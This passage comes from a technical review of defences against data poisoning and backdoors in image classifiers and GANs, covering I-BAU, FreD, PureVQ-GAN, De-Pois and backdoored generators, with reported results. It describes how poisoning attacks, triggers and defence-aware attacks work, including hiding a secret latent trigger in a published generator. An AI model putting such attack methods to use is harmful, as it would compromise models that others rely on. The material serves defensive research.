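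Neural Cleanse fits this formula too, but it finishes the inner part before starting the outer one. I-BAU alternates between them because the most harmful δ changes as the model learns. Simple alternation was erratic in 20 trial runs. The inner search always stops short of the most harmful δ, which distorts the gradient for θ, so I-BAU adds a correction.

Suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2 and θ is 2. The worst δ is then 2, and the slope for θ, which equals δ, is also 2. If the search stops at δ = 1, the slope is 1, half the correct value. I-BAU estimates how fast the worst δ changes with θ (here, one for one) and multiplies this rate by the remaining slope in δ, which is θ − δ = 1. Adding the product to the first slope gives the correct value, 2. In a real network the correction is only approximate.

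With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU cut the attack success rates of seven triggers from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. Another backdoor made the model assign triggered images from each class to the next class, so all ten classes were targets. I-BAU reduced its success rate from 85% to 10.5% but lowered accuracy by six points. Neural Cleanse only reduced the success rate to 82.9%.

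I-BAU still needs clean images, and it lowers accuracy more when it has fewer of them. For a model with a watermark trigger, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.2% when Zeng and colleagues used 2,500 clean images, and to 76.9% when they used 100.

### From noise to faces

DeepInspect's model inversion changes pixels directly until the model assigns the image to a chosen class y. Without further constraints, the search does not favor realistic images. It can adjust thousands of pixels independently, and it usually finds a pattern that the model classifies as y long before it produces a recognizable image.

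Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tested pixel-by-pixel inversion on face recognition in *The Secret Revealer*. They trained three networks on photographs of 1,000 celebrities, inverted the networks, and used a separate classifier to identify the people in the resulting images. Its accuracy was 0%. The inverted networks did assign the images to the intended people, so the images were in effect adversarial examples.

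Their own method, generative model inversion (GMI), searches a GAN's latent vectors instead of pixels. They train the GAN on public face photographs of other people, and then solve

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\; -D(G(z))-\lambda\log f_y(G(z))$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that the model gives to class y. The first term rewards images that the discriminator D finds realistic. (D belongs to a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator gives an open-ended score instead of a probability.) The second term rewards images that the model assigns to y, and has a weight λ of 100. Unlike GAN inversion, GMI has no given image to match, only a class.

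The separate classifier recognised the right person in 28% to 46% of GMI's images, depending on the network. A GAN used without the inverted network scored 0%, so the identities came from that network. When Zhang and colleagues trained the GAN on a rather different collection of faces, GMI's accuracy fell by more than 20 points in one test, though aligning and cropping the faces recovered much of the loss.

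Later work improved GMI as a privacy attack. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) added diversity to the objective, so that the method returns varied images of a class. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) notes that most attacks of this type need a GAN and full access to the model, which can make them impractical. The need for full access matters less for a defender, who already holds the model.

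### Good-looking images were not enough

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) introduced FreD in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*. (This is a third Chen, after those of InfoGAN and DeepInspect.) They first tested whether GMI's images could replace clean ones in I-BAU. On a backdoored GTSRB model, they tried GMI and a version they call GMI+, which uses StyleGAN, a generator known for sharp images. The GMI+ images looked almost perfect, but repairing the model with them left an average attack success rate more than ten times as high as repairing it with clean images, and the rate varied a lot between runs.

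They traced this to two kinds of instability, one of which is sensitivity to small changes in the image. I-BAU's inner search starts from a perturbation of zero and moves towards higher loss. If a tiny perturbation is enough to change the model's predictions on the reconstructed images, the search finds that perturbation, and the model unlearns it instead of the trigger. I-BAU found a perturbation of size 41.4 with clean images, 32.2 with GMI and 35.7 with GMI+.

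The other kind concerns small changes to the model. A trained model is already fitted to its training images, so their loss hardly changes when its parameters shift a little. For 90% of the clean images, the total slope of the loss with respect to the parameters was at most 0.001, while the slopes for the GMI and GMI+ images were higher and more spread out. Fine-tuning on images with higher slopes moves the parameters away from values that worked, and clean accuracy drops quickly.

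### Two losses for stability

FreD adds one loss for each problem:

$$L_{dp}=-\cos\big(f(G(z)),\,f(G(z)+\delta)\big)\qquad L_{mp}=\big\|\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(G(z)),y)\big\|_1$$

The data-perturbation loss $L_{dp}$ compares the model's raw outputs with and without a perturbation δ. If the outputs for three classes change from (4, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.94, and the loss is −0.94. If they change to (1, 4, 0), the predicted class changes and the loss rises to −0.47. The model-perturbation loss $L_{mp}$ is the total slope with respect to the parameters, so lowering it selects images for which small parameter changes have little effect.

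Chen and colleagues added each loss to GMI separately, with three different weights:

| Loss added | Weight | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data perturbation | 10 | 75% | 27% |
| Data perturbation | 100 | 82% | 8% |
| Data perturbation | 1,000 | 72% | 2% |
| Model perturbation | 10 | 94% | 42% |
| Model perturbation | 100 | 96% | 49% |
| Model perturbation | 1,000 | 97% | 37% |

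The data-perturbation loss removes the backdoor but leaves accuracy low, and the model-perturbation loss does the opposite. In another test, with a square trigger on GTSRB, using both losses raised accuracy from 86.5% to 94.5% and lowered the attack success rate from 10.1% to 5.9%.

In the tests in the table, δ was random noise, which is a weak test of stability. The full method looks for the single perturbation that most disturbs a whole batch of images, even after the images have adapted to it. Solving this exactly would mean remaking the batch for every candidate δ. FreD instead updates the images and the perturbation in turn:

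1. Take a trial step in the latent vectors that makes the images more stable against the current δ.
2. Keep the trial images fixed and move δ in the direction that most changes the model's output on them.
3. Go back to the latent vectors from before the trial step and take a real step with the new δ. This step lowers the sum of all the losses, including GMI's two.

The trial step keeps δ from being fitted to weaknesses that the images are about to lose. FreD runs 4,500 such rounds for each class. I-BAU's perturbation had a size of 39.2 with the finished images, close to the 41.4 with clean images.

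### How well FreD repairs a model

The main tests cover three datasets, each with a GAN trained on different images of a similar kind. The GAN was trained on Chinese traffic signs for the German signs of GTSRB, on CelebA for the faces of PubFig, and on STL-10 for the everyday objects of CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues used 20 images per class for signs and faces, and 40 for CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, averaged over the attacks.

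| Images used for repair | GTSRB, 8 attacks | CIFAR-10, 9 attacks | PubFig, 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 97% / 5% | 85% / 7% | 86% / 17% |
| FreD | 93% / 7% | 81% / 6% | 82% / 20% |
| GMI | 88% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 80% / 33% |
| Pixel inversion | 63% / 26% | 46% / 25% | 14% / 34% |
| None (CLP) | 68% / 29% | 58% / 32% | 2% / 88% |

CLP, in the last row, is an earlier data-free method. It deletes neurons whose output reacts very sharply to changes in their input, assuming that these carry the backdoor. Chen and colleagues explain that this assumption fails for triggers that change the image a lot, since such triggers can work without unusually sensitive neurons.

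On GTSRB, FreD reduced the attack success rate to 10% or less for seven of the eight attacks. Against WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, pixel inversion left a success rate of 97% and severely reduced the model's accuracy, while FreD left a success rate of 5% and an accuracy of 94%. The eighth attack, Blend, mixes a faint second picture into the image and still succeeded 22% of the time. On PubFig, Blend succeeded 52% of the time after repair with FreD, but also 44% of the time after repair with clean images, so much of that failure is due to I-BAU.

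Repair greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, even when it uses clean images. Eight of the nine models started at 93% or 94%, and the model with a square trigger had 71% accuracy after repair with FreD and 81% after repair with clean images. An owner who needs high accuracy might prefer another model.

The GAN's training data also affect the repair. After repair, one attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 5% of the time with the usual GAN, 2% with one trained on Tiny-ImageNet, and 24% with one trained on Caltech-256. Caltech-256 was the smallest of these collections, with about 30,600 photographs, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the GAN did not learn enough from it.

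FreD's images also work with other repair methods. Chen and colleagues used them in Neural Cleanse against six attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate afterwards was about 15%, compared with 16% using clean images and 74% using images from pixel inversion. DeepInspect would probably have had better results if its model inversion had used a GAN, at least on colour photographs.

### One clean image per class

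If the defender has a few clean images, FreD can add a loss that pulls the reconstructions' features towards those of the clean images. Chen and colleagues tried this with one clean image per class and 20 reconstructions. Each cell again shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Model and trigger | 1 clean image per class | 20 clean images per class | 1 clean image and 20 from FreD |
|---|---|---|---|
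| GTSRB, faint smooth pattern | 93% / 100% | 98% / 1% | 98% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger varies by image | 52% / 18% | 82% / 3% | 85% / 1% |
| PubFig, watermark | 44% / 35% | 86% / 3% | 86% / 0% |

FreD with one clean image narrowly beats 20 clean images, but the comparison covers only one attack per dataset. Its gain over a single clean image is large in every row. A better fine-tuning method may reduce the need for reconstructions. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) reports that its method works "reasonably well" on CIFAR-10 with one clean image per class and no reconstructions.

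### Do the reconstructions contain the trigger?

FreD risks reproducing the trigger when it reconstructs the target class. It searches for images that the model assigns to that class, and including the trigger is the easiest way to get that result. Trigger recovery relies on this. Retraining on reconstructions that contain the trigger and carry the target label would strengthen the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues checked this on GTSRB models with several kinds of trigger. They reconstructed 100 images per class and ran them through a trigger detector that had scored 100% on held-out images. It found no triggers. They then adjusted the latent vectors to bring each reconstruction as close as possible to a copy of itself with the trigger added, and the detector still found none. This second test is stronger because it searches for the trigger directly, but a gradient search can get stuck before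 it finds an image that the generator could make.

The repairs reduced most attacks' success rates to 10% or less. This is further evidence that the target-class images contained no working triggers, because such triggers would have made that reduction very unlikely.

### The proof

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that the trigger cannot appear. It rests on four assumptions:

- The generator is Lipschitz, which means that moving the latent vector by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance.
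- Latent vectors longer than some bound B produce only meaningless images. Images with triggers are meaningful, so their latent vectors must be shorter than B.
- Every triggered image lies at a distance of at least 1 from every clean one.
- The GAN trained on clean data and reached equilibrium, so neither network can gain by changing its strategy.

Suppose that some latent vector does produce a triggered image. By the Lipschitz assumption, all latent vectors within a distance of 1/L of it produce images within a distance of 1 of the triggered one, and the proof counts these as triggered too. Latent vectors follow a normal distribution, so G must sometimes draw one from this region. If p is the number of entries in the latent vector, the probability q of this is at least

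$$q\ge\Big(\frac{1}{L\sqrt2}\Big)^{p}\,\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. But a discriminator could score the triggered images as fake without misjudging any clean image, and G would do better to replace them with clean ones. At least one network can therefore improve its payoff by q/2 or more, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

### Testing the assumptions

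In practice, q is too small for the theorem to be useful. With 100 latent entries, L = 1 and B = 10, q/2 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰². (B can hardly be smaller, since a random latent vector with 100 entries typically has a norm of about 10.) The theorem therefore rules out triggers only if training ends within 3 × 10⁻¹⁰² of equilibrium, which is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. A larger L makes this margin even smaller. At exact equilibrium the result is true but almost trivial, because G then reproduces the clean data, which contain no triggers.

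The Lipschitz assumption is mild, since most standard generators satisfy it for some L. The evidence for the bound B is that images became meaningless when latent vectors were a million times longer than usual, which doesn't show where the bound lies.

The distance assumption fails for some real triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 in a CIFAR-10 image means changing every colour value by about 4.6 out of 255, and faint triggers can be smaller than that. The single bright pixel in BadNets moves a digit image a distance of 1 at most. A trigger that occurs naturally, like GCB's unusual colours, breaks the assumption completely, because clean images already have it and a GAN trained on them can produce it. FreD's tests did not include such an attack.

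Clean training data for the GAN seems less critical in practice. When Chen and colleagues put faint triggers into 1% or 2% of the GAN's training images, the detector found none in the reconstructions. With triggers in half of the training images, it found them in only 2% of the reconstructions. This supports FreD but not the proof, since a GAN at equilibrium would have put triggers in half of its output. GANs often fail to learn some details of their data, which helps the defender here. The test covers accidental contamination, but someone who deliberately poisons a generator can do much more.

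So the case for FreD's safety rests on experiments with unnatural triggers, mostly on traffic signs.

### When synthetic data do pass on a backdoor

The choice of generator seems essential. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) distilled ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models, each with a different type of trigger. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher". No backdoor passed to the student when they used 10,000 clean images, but with three methods that use no original data, three to eight of the ten backdoors passed, depending on the method, with attack success rates above 90%.

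Two of these methods create images on which teacher and student disagree, and a trigger causes that kind of disagreement. Unlike FreD, they do not restrict the images to those that a GAN trained on clean photographs can produce. The other method uses patches cut from a single unrelated picture, which cannot contain the trigger, yet some backdoors still passed to the student. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's outputs alone can carry a backdoor. FreD avoids this by labelling each reconstruction with the class it was made for instead of copying the model's full output.

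An attacker who expects FreD might try to spoil its reconstructions. *Trap-MID* (2024) protects private training data by planting trapdoors in a model. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a defense against model inversion through data poisoning. If such trapdoors can mislead a privacy attack, they might also mislead a defender who inverts the model to repair it.

### Later ways to do without clean data

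More recent defences often use synthetic images from diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs as image generators. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) repairs backdoored CLIP networks using images that a text-to-image model generated from captions. Repair with these images completely removed a striped trigger but slightly reduced clean accuracy. The suspect model is not used to generate the images, so it cannot introduce a trigger into them. But this works only for classes that a caption can describe. A face recognition model's classes are particular people, most of whom are missing from the training data of text-to-image models. FreD can recover some information about their faces from the face recognition model itself.

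*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) repairs backdoored diffusion models and finds no significant difference between fine-tuning them on synthetic images and on real ones. Some new methods for ordinary classifiers still assume clean data. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), for example, needs a small clean set and the attacker's target class.

A low attack success rate after repair may not be enough to show that a defense worked. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) re-examines I-BAU and several similar methods by attacking the repaired models again and remeasuring the success rate. FreD's tests include only the first measurement.

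Other defenders leave the model unchanged and clean each image before it goes in, much as Defense-GAN did for adversarial examples. *SemPurify* (2026) removes triggers from incoming images, using their semantic content to guide the restoration, for cases where the defender can neither access the model's internals nor obtain clean data for the task. Cleaning the inputs avoids the loss of accuracy from retraining, but the backdoor stays in the model, so every image needs cleaning, which can be slow. According to *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), ZIP, which cleans images with a ready-made diffusion model, requires a comparatively large amount of computation.

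## PureVQ-GAN, De-Pois and discriminator filters: cleaning or screening training images

FreD repairs a classifier that has already been trained. Someone training their own classifier can act earlier by cleaning every image in the dataset or rejecting suspicious ones. PureVQ-GAN cleans images by passing them through a network that can keep only limited detail. De-Pois and simpler discriminator filters reject images that a GAN's discriminator scores low.

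### Squeezing an image through a codebook

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues introduced the cleaning method in *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025). They adapted the VQ-GAN, an image compressor trained with a discriminator. On a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, it works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into an 8-by-8 grid of feature vectors, each with 256 numbers.
2. The network replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 vectors, which it learned during training.
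3. A decoder turns the new grid back into an image.

The classifier then trains on the decoded images, with their labels unchanged.

The second step limits how much detail reaches the output. Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the grid of 64 choices holds 64 × 9 = 576 bits, or 72 bytes. The original image has 3,072 colour values of one byte each. Two images that lead to the same 64 choices produce identical outputs, so a perturbation affects the output only if it changes at least one choice.

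Suppose feature vectors have two numbers and the codebook has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The encoder turns a clean patch of fur into (0.9, 0.2), and the same patch with a faint perturbation into (0.8, 0.3). Their squared distances from (1, 0) are 0.05 and 0.13, and from (0, 1) they are 1.45 and 1.13. Quantization replaces both vectors with (1, 0), the nearer entry, which removes the perturbation. An ordinary autoencoder would pass (0.8, 0.3) on to its decoder, which could reproduce the perturbation.

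The lookup can also enlarge a perturbation. A patch at (0.55, 0.45) becomes (1, 0), but a perturbation of (−0.1, 0.1) moves it to (0.45, 0.55), which becomes (0, 1). The two entries are ten times as far apart as the two feature vectors. Branch and colleagues argue that poison cannot precisely control which entries the network selects, which is plausible when the attacker designed the poison without considering the codebook.

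### What each loss term does

The encoder, codebook and decoder train together to minimise

$$L_G=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\beta\,\|z_e-\text{sg}[e_q]\|_2^2+\|\text{sg}[z_e]-e_q\|_2^2+\lambda L_{\text{GAN}}$$

Here x is the image, x̂ its reconstruction, $z_e$ the encoder's vectors and $e_q$ the codebook entries that replace them. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed.

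The first term makes the reconstruction resemble the original. The second moves the encoder's vectors towards their codebook entries, and the third moves the entries towards the vectors. For the clean patch of fur, the squared distance between the vector and its entry is 0.05, so with β = 0.25 the second term is 0.0125 and the third is 0.05. Without the last two terms, vectors and entries could drift apart, and replacing a vector with its entry would then lose far more of the image.

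The last term, weighted by λ = 0.1, is the ordinary GAN objective with reconstructions in place of generated images. It counteracts the blurriness that the squared error tends to cause.

When Branch and colleagues left out the discriminator, the defence still worked well, but the images were blurry and the classifier became less accurate. They credit the discriminator with helping to reject poison, but this test suggests that the codebook rejects most of the poison and the discriminator mainly preserves accuracy. A codebook of only 64 entries, or 384 bits per image, reduced the attacks' success to about zero. Larger codebooks mostly improved the reconstructions, with little gain beyond 512 entries.

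### Results against three attacks

The tests on CIFAR-10 used three attacks that add faint perturbations to correctly labelled images, typically at most 8 out of 255 per colour value:

- Gradient Matching makes poisoned images that push the model's parameters in the same direction as a false label on one chosen test image would.
- Bullseye Polytope places the features of the poisoned images around those of a chosen test image, so that the model gives it their label.
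- Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern optimised to be highly typical of the target class.

For Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope, poison success is the share of runs in which the model misclassifies the chosen image as intended. For Narcissus, it is the attack success rate, averaged over ten target classes. Each cell below gives poison success and then clean accuracy. The figures for the other methods match those in *PureGen* (2024) by Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, largely the same group.

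| Cleaning method | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% | 46% / 89.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.0% | 1.78% / 92.9% | 0% / 90.4% |
| Diffusion model | 0% / 90.9% | 1.64% / 91.0% | 0% / 91.5% |
| Energy-based model | 1% / 93.0% | 1.39% / 92.9% | 0% / 87.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 1.64% / 94.6% | 0% / 91.4% |

PureVQ-GAN removes nearly all the poison, but saving the images as JPEGs does too, so this poison is not a very demanding test for a new defence. Clean accuracy is one to three points higher with PureVQ-GAN than with JPEG compression.

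How much the zeros show also depends on the number of runs. Bhat and colleagues ran Gradient Matching 100 times and Bullseye Polytope 50 times. If Branch and colleagues did the same, a method with a true failure rate of 3% against Gradient Matching would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero. The Bullseye Polytope column may also be an unfair comparison, because Branch and colleagues give a poison rate of 1% of the training data for every attack, while the earlier figures in that column come from tests at 10%.

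PureVQ-GAN is also meant to clean test images before classification. This could disable the Narcissus trigger even if the classifier had learned the backdoor, so a low attack success rate does not prove that the classifier has no backdoor. An owner who relies on PureVQ-GAN should keep using it after training.

### What data the codebook came from

Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images they wanted to clean, so the owner needs no trusted data. They reason that because 99% of the images are clean, the network learns what natural images look like rather than how to reproduce the poison.

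PureVQ-GAN was trained on the 99% of CIFAR-10 that was not poisoned. Its paper describes this as PureGen's training protocol, but Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen's main CIFAR-10 cleaners on 70,000 ImageNet pictures from another dataset, CINIC-10. They called it "cheating" to train a cleaner on the original CIFAR-10, which contains clean versions of the poisoned images. PureVQ-GAN did not have those clean versions, but training on the rest of CIFAR-10 should still help it reproduce CIFAR-10 photographs better than a network trained on different ones, which may explain part of its lead in clean accuracy.

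### Diffusion and energy-based cleaning

An energy-based model gives each image x a number E(x), its energy, which is low for natural images. Cleaning moves the image downhill in small steps, with some random noise:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,\nabla E(x_t)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here η is the step size and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise. According to *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021), early versions typically needed more than 1,000 steps per image. Bhat and colleagues used 150, which is about when the purified image becomes closer to its clean original than to its poisoned version. With far too many steps, the image would lose the features of its class.

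A diffusion model adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step. Bhat and colleagues used 75 steps. They trained the model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, which left it unable to generate realistic images from scratch but made it better at cleaning poisoned ones. With a Narcissus trigger of twice the usual strength, the attack succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 9.1% when the model was trained on all 1,000 levels.

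*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reports that researchers usually blamed the weakness of earlier cleaners on mode collapse in GANs and on the poor image quality of energy-based models. Mode collapse should be less of a problem for PureVQ-GAN than for a cleaner like Defense-GAN, because PureVQ-GAN's decoder starts from the features of a particular photograph rather than a random latent vector.

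PureVQ-GAN needs a single pass per image, which Branch and colleagues say makes it more than 50 times as fast as the iterative methods, though they publish no timings. In Bhat and colleagues' tests, cleaning CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion model, while training the classifier took 3,690 seconds. At 50 times those speeds, cleaning would take about 18 or 84 seconds, saving 15 minutes or a little over an hour. The saving would matter more for a large dataset. This estimate excludes the time to train PureVQ-GAN, which had 300 million parameters in the main tests.

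The iterative methods have been tested against stronger attacks, and sometimes failed. When Narcissus poisoned 10% of the training set, which is the whole target class, its success rate was 6.4% after diffusion cleaning and 52.5% after energy-based cleaning. Also doubling the strength of the perturbations raised these rates to 69.4% and 77.5%, and the best combination of the two methods reduced the rate only to 53.8%. Branch and colleagues did not report results for PureVQ-GAN at these attack strengths.

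Cleaning also reduces accuracy more on more varied photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.3% with the energy-based model and to 50.5% with the diffusion model. PureVQ-GAN has results only for CIFAR-10. Branch and colleagues call its reconstructions nearly lossless, with a typical error equivalent to less than 3 out of 255 per colour value. That is surprisingly precise for an image stored in 72 bytes, and an independent check would be useful, especially on larger pictures.

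Cleaning can undo some availability attacks too. The neural tangent generalization attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.5%. Energy-based cleaning raised it to 85.2%, and JPEG compression alone raised it to 79.2%. Bhat and colleagues did little testing of such attacks, partly because artists may have good reasons to use them.

### Poison that is not a faint perturbation

PureVQ-GAN does not change labels, so it cannot correct the stop signs that BadNets labels "speed limit". It may not remove their triggers either, since a codebook that can represent ordinary photographs may well reproduce a yellow square. GCB looks even harder to clean, because its oddly coloured horses are genuine photographs whose colours a good cleaner should preserve. None of these attacks appears in the PureVQ-GAN tests.

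*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to correct both images and labels. It adds and removes noise several times, and after each round a classifier trained on the poisoned dataset labels the result. A clean image usually keeps its label throughout, while a triggered image's label tends to change from the target class back to the true class as the trigger fades. The method then keeps a cleaned version of the image and gives it the corrected label.

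In tests against nine backdoor attacks, this method found more of the poison in CIFAR-10 than four older filters did, by 37 to 57 percentage points. The dataset's owner needs a diffusion model pre-trained on similar images, but no trusted examples from the dataset itself. A trigger that occurs naturally might still get past the filter, because the diffusion model would probably leave it in the image.

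### De-Pois and its three steps

*De-Pois* comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who are unrelated to the Chens of InfoGAN, DeepInspect and FreD. They wanted a filter that does not depend on knowing the attack. The owner supplies some trusted data, by default 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a conditional GAN on the trusted images and generate more, until the trusted set is as large as the original training set. A separate classifier, the authenticator, predicts the label of each generated image, and its errors feed back into the GAN's training.
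2. Train a second conditional GAN (a Wasserstein GAN, like GMI's) on the enlarged set and keep only its discriminator.
3. Score every untrusted image together with its label, and reject it if the score is below a threshold.

The authenticator improved the generated CIFAR-10 images, lowering their Fréchet inception distance from 51.0 to 15.2. The distance for real images was 2.1.

Chen and colleagues call the second discriminator a "mimic model" because it is supposed to imitate a classifier trained on clean data. The name is a little misleading, because the discriminator scores an image together with its label, like any conditional discriminator, instead of predicting a class.

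The threshold is 1.96 standard deviations below the average score on the enlarged set. On CIFAR-10, the average was −0.573 and the standard deviation was 0.211, which puts the threshold at −0.986. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, the filter wrongly rejects about 2.5% of clean images. That would be at most 1,000 of the 40,000 untrusted images, a loss most owners could accept.

### How well De-Pois detected poison

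The main tests covered four attacks, including pGAN. The next table gives the results with 20% trusted data and one poisoned example for every five clean ones. Accuracy is the share of examples that the filter sorts correctly. The F1 score combines the share of examples of one kind that the filter finds with how often it is right when it reports that kind.

| Attack and data | Accuracy | F1 score |
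|---|---|---|
| Targeted clean-label attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| pGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Label flipping, points in a plane | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Attack on regression, house prices | 0.84 | 0.91 |

These average 0.85 and 0.87, although the paper's abstract claims more than 0.9 for both. With 30% trusted data, the averages are still only 0.88 and 0.89.

pGAN was the hardest to detect. If the test data had the same mix of clean and poisoned images as the training set, a filter that accepted everything would have an accuracy of about 80%, slightly above De-Pois's 78%. The weak result makes sense, because pGAN trains its generator to satisfy a discriminator, and De-Pois checks the images with another discriminator. Chen and colleagues set pGAN's weight α to 0.5, and they acknowledge that larger values make the poison harder to find. An older outlier filter had a lower accuracy (0.64)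 but a slightly higher F1 score (0.72).

Chen and colleagues also tested De-Pois on MNIST against the generative poisoning attack of Yang and colleagues. De-Pois's accuracy was on average 13 points higher than the outlier filter's. They present this as further evidence that De-Pois works against poison from a generator, but they made the poison for this test with the direct gradient method rather than the autoencoder. They did not test De-Pois against backdoors.

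De-Pois also depends heavily on the trusted data. When the trusted share fell from 5% to 0.5%, accuracy and F1 fell from about 90% to 70%, averaged over the attacks other than pGAN. Poison in the trusted set lowered performance by about ten points, and it dropped quickly once more than 20% of that set was poisoned. Performance also fell when some classes had no trusted examples.

An owner with 10,000 trusted images could instead use the fine-tuning method FT-SAM, which needed only 2,500 to remove most of GCB's backdoor. De-Pois is also slow to set up. On an ordinary graphics card, its first GAN took 544 seconds for every 500 images it made, and its second took 654 seconds for every 500 it trained on. If these times grow in proportion to the number of images, preparing the filter for CIFAR-10 would take about 30 hours. Once prepared, it screens 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in about a tenth of a second.

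### One discriminator for one digit

Smutny (2025) tried a simpler filter, meant for a class that an owner particularly wants to protect, such as stop signs. For each of the ten MNIST digits, he trained a GAN on 1,000 clean images of that digit and kept its discriminator as the filter.

To test whether the discriminators could detect false labels, Smutny gave each one 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 of the others. The discriminator for 0 separated them clearly, and most of the others did so less clearly. The discriminator for 4 failed, because 1s and 9s scored higher than real 4s. Such filters are prone to this failure because a discriminator never learns to reject a good 1 if its generator never produces one. An ordinary classifier learns the differences between digits directly and may need less trusted data. Turner and colleagues' label filter used 1,024 trusted images, while ten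 of Smutny's discriminators need 10,000.

His second test used correctly labelled digits, half of them perturbed with FGSM. In the detailed results, the discriminators caught every perturbed image once the perturbation size reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit, although the abstract gives the threshold as 0.20.

The filter is reliable mainly against poison that a person could see. On the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.2 changes a pixel by 51 out of 255 grey levels, which would leave obvious grey patches on the black background of an MNIST digit. The attacks in the PureVQ-GAN tests typically change each value by at most 8 levels. Smutny's appendix shows that perturbations of only 0.01 can raise an attack's success rate if enough training images carry them.

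The perfect detection rate also comes with many false alarms. Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images, so if the scores are spread evenly around that average, the filter rejects about half of the clean images. He considers false alarms a minor problem because a person can review the rejected images. Manual review may be practical for one small class, but reviewing half of a large dataset would defeat the purpose of an automatic filter. He recommends the filter only as a first layer alongside other defences.

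### Attackers who know the defence

*OTAD* (2024) notes that attackers can compute gradients through a generative cleaner and make perturbations that it will not remove. The attacker's task is harder at training time, because the poison has to survive the cleaner or filter and still have the intended effect on a classifier that the owner has not yet trained.

Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq tested De-Pois on MNIST against attackers who knew about the filter, in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (2022). The combined accuracy of filter and classifier fell from about 100% to well below half. But the main results use plainly visible perturbations of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at that size even an attack that ignored the filter did much of the same damage. The test shows that the filter can be fooled, but it doesn't show that the poison would then work, because they did not train a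 classifier on the images that got through.

*ECLIPSE* cleans images with a diffusion model trained on a very small set of clean images that is first enlarged. Its developers report that it withstood an attack they designed specifically against it.

Branch and colleagues report no such test for PureVQ-GAN, although they write that attackers "cannot bypass" the codebook. Smutny reports none for his filter either, and the main PureGen experiments use attacks from earlier work that were not designed to survive cleaning. The codebook lookup gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a small change to a feature vector usually leaves the selected entry the same and otherwise switches it abruptly. Athalye and colleagues found that obstacles of this kind often make a defence look stronger than it is. However, the owner trains the codebook after the poison has arrived, so the attacker has to develop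 the poison against a substitute codebook. Whether that poison would still work after cleaning with a different codebook is unknown.

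## When the generator itself is poisoned

Several of the defences above need a generator, which the user may not have trained. FreD, for example, assumes a GAN trained on clean data. The StyleGAN model for faces took more than 41 days to train on one high-end graphics card, so most users will download a trained copy, and a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in it.

A backdoored generator makes normal images from ordinary latent vectors and the attacker's chosen output from a secret one. The secret latent vector is the trigger. (A generator predicts no class, so its backdoor is a learned rule about which image to produce.)

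Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, give the attacker two aims. Fidelity means the trigger produces the target image. Stealth means ordinary latent vectors produce the same output as they would in an unpoisoned generator. In most of their tests, the target is an icon of a devil's face, hidden in a generator of digits or small photographs.

Both aims are compatible because a user will practically never draw the secret latent vector by chance. Its 100 entries come from a normal distribution, so any exact vector has probability zero. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to control the generator's input or predict it. For instance, the attacker could publish the generator with sample code that fixes the random seed, and use a latent vector that this code will draw as the trigger. Rawat and colleagues argue that even an unused backdoor can harm a company, which might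 have to assure its customers that no offensive image ever entered its products.

### Why poisoned data alone works badly

The obvious method, adding copies of the target image to the GAN's training data, works poorly because a GAN learns to imitate the whole mixture. If 10% of the training images are devil's faces, about one in ten generated images should also be a devil's face, and the user will notice immediately. The training data also contain no latent vectors, so the attacker cannot use them to tie the face to a particular vector. Rawat and colleagues had to make the target at least 10% of the training data to get a reasonable copy of it, and at that level the attack was poorly hidden and training became unstable.

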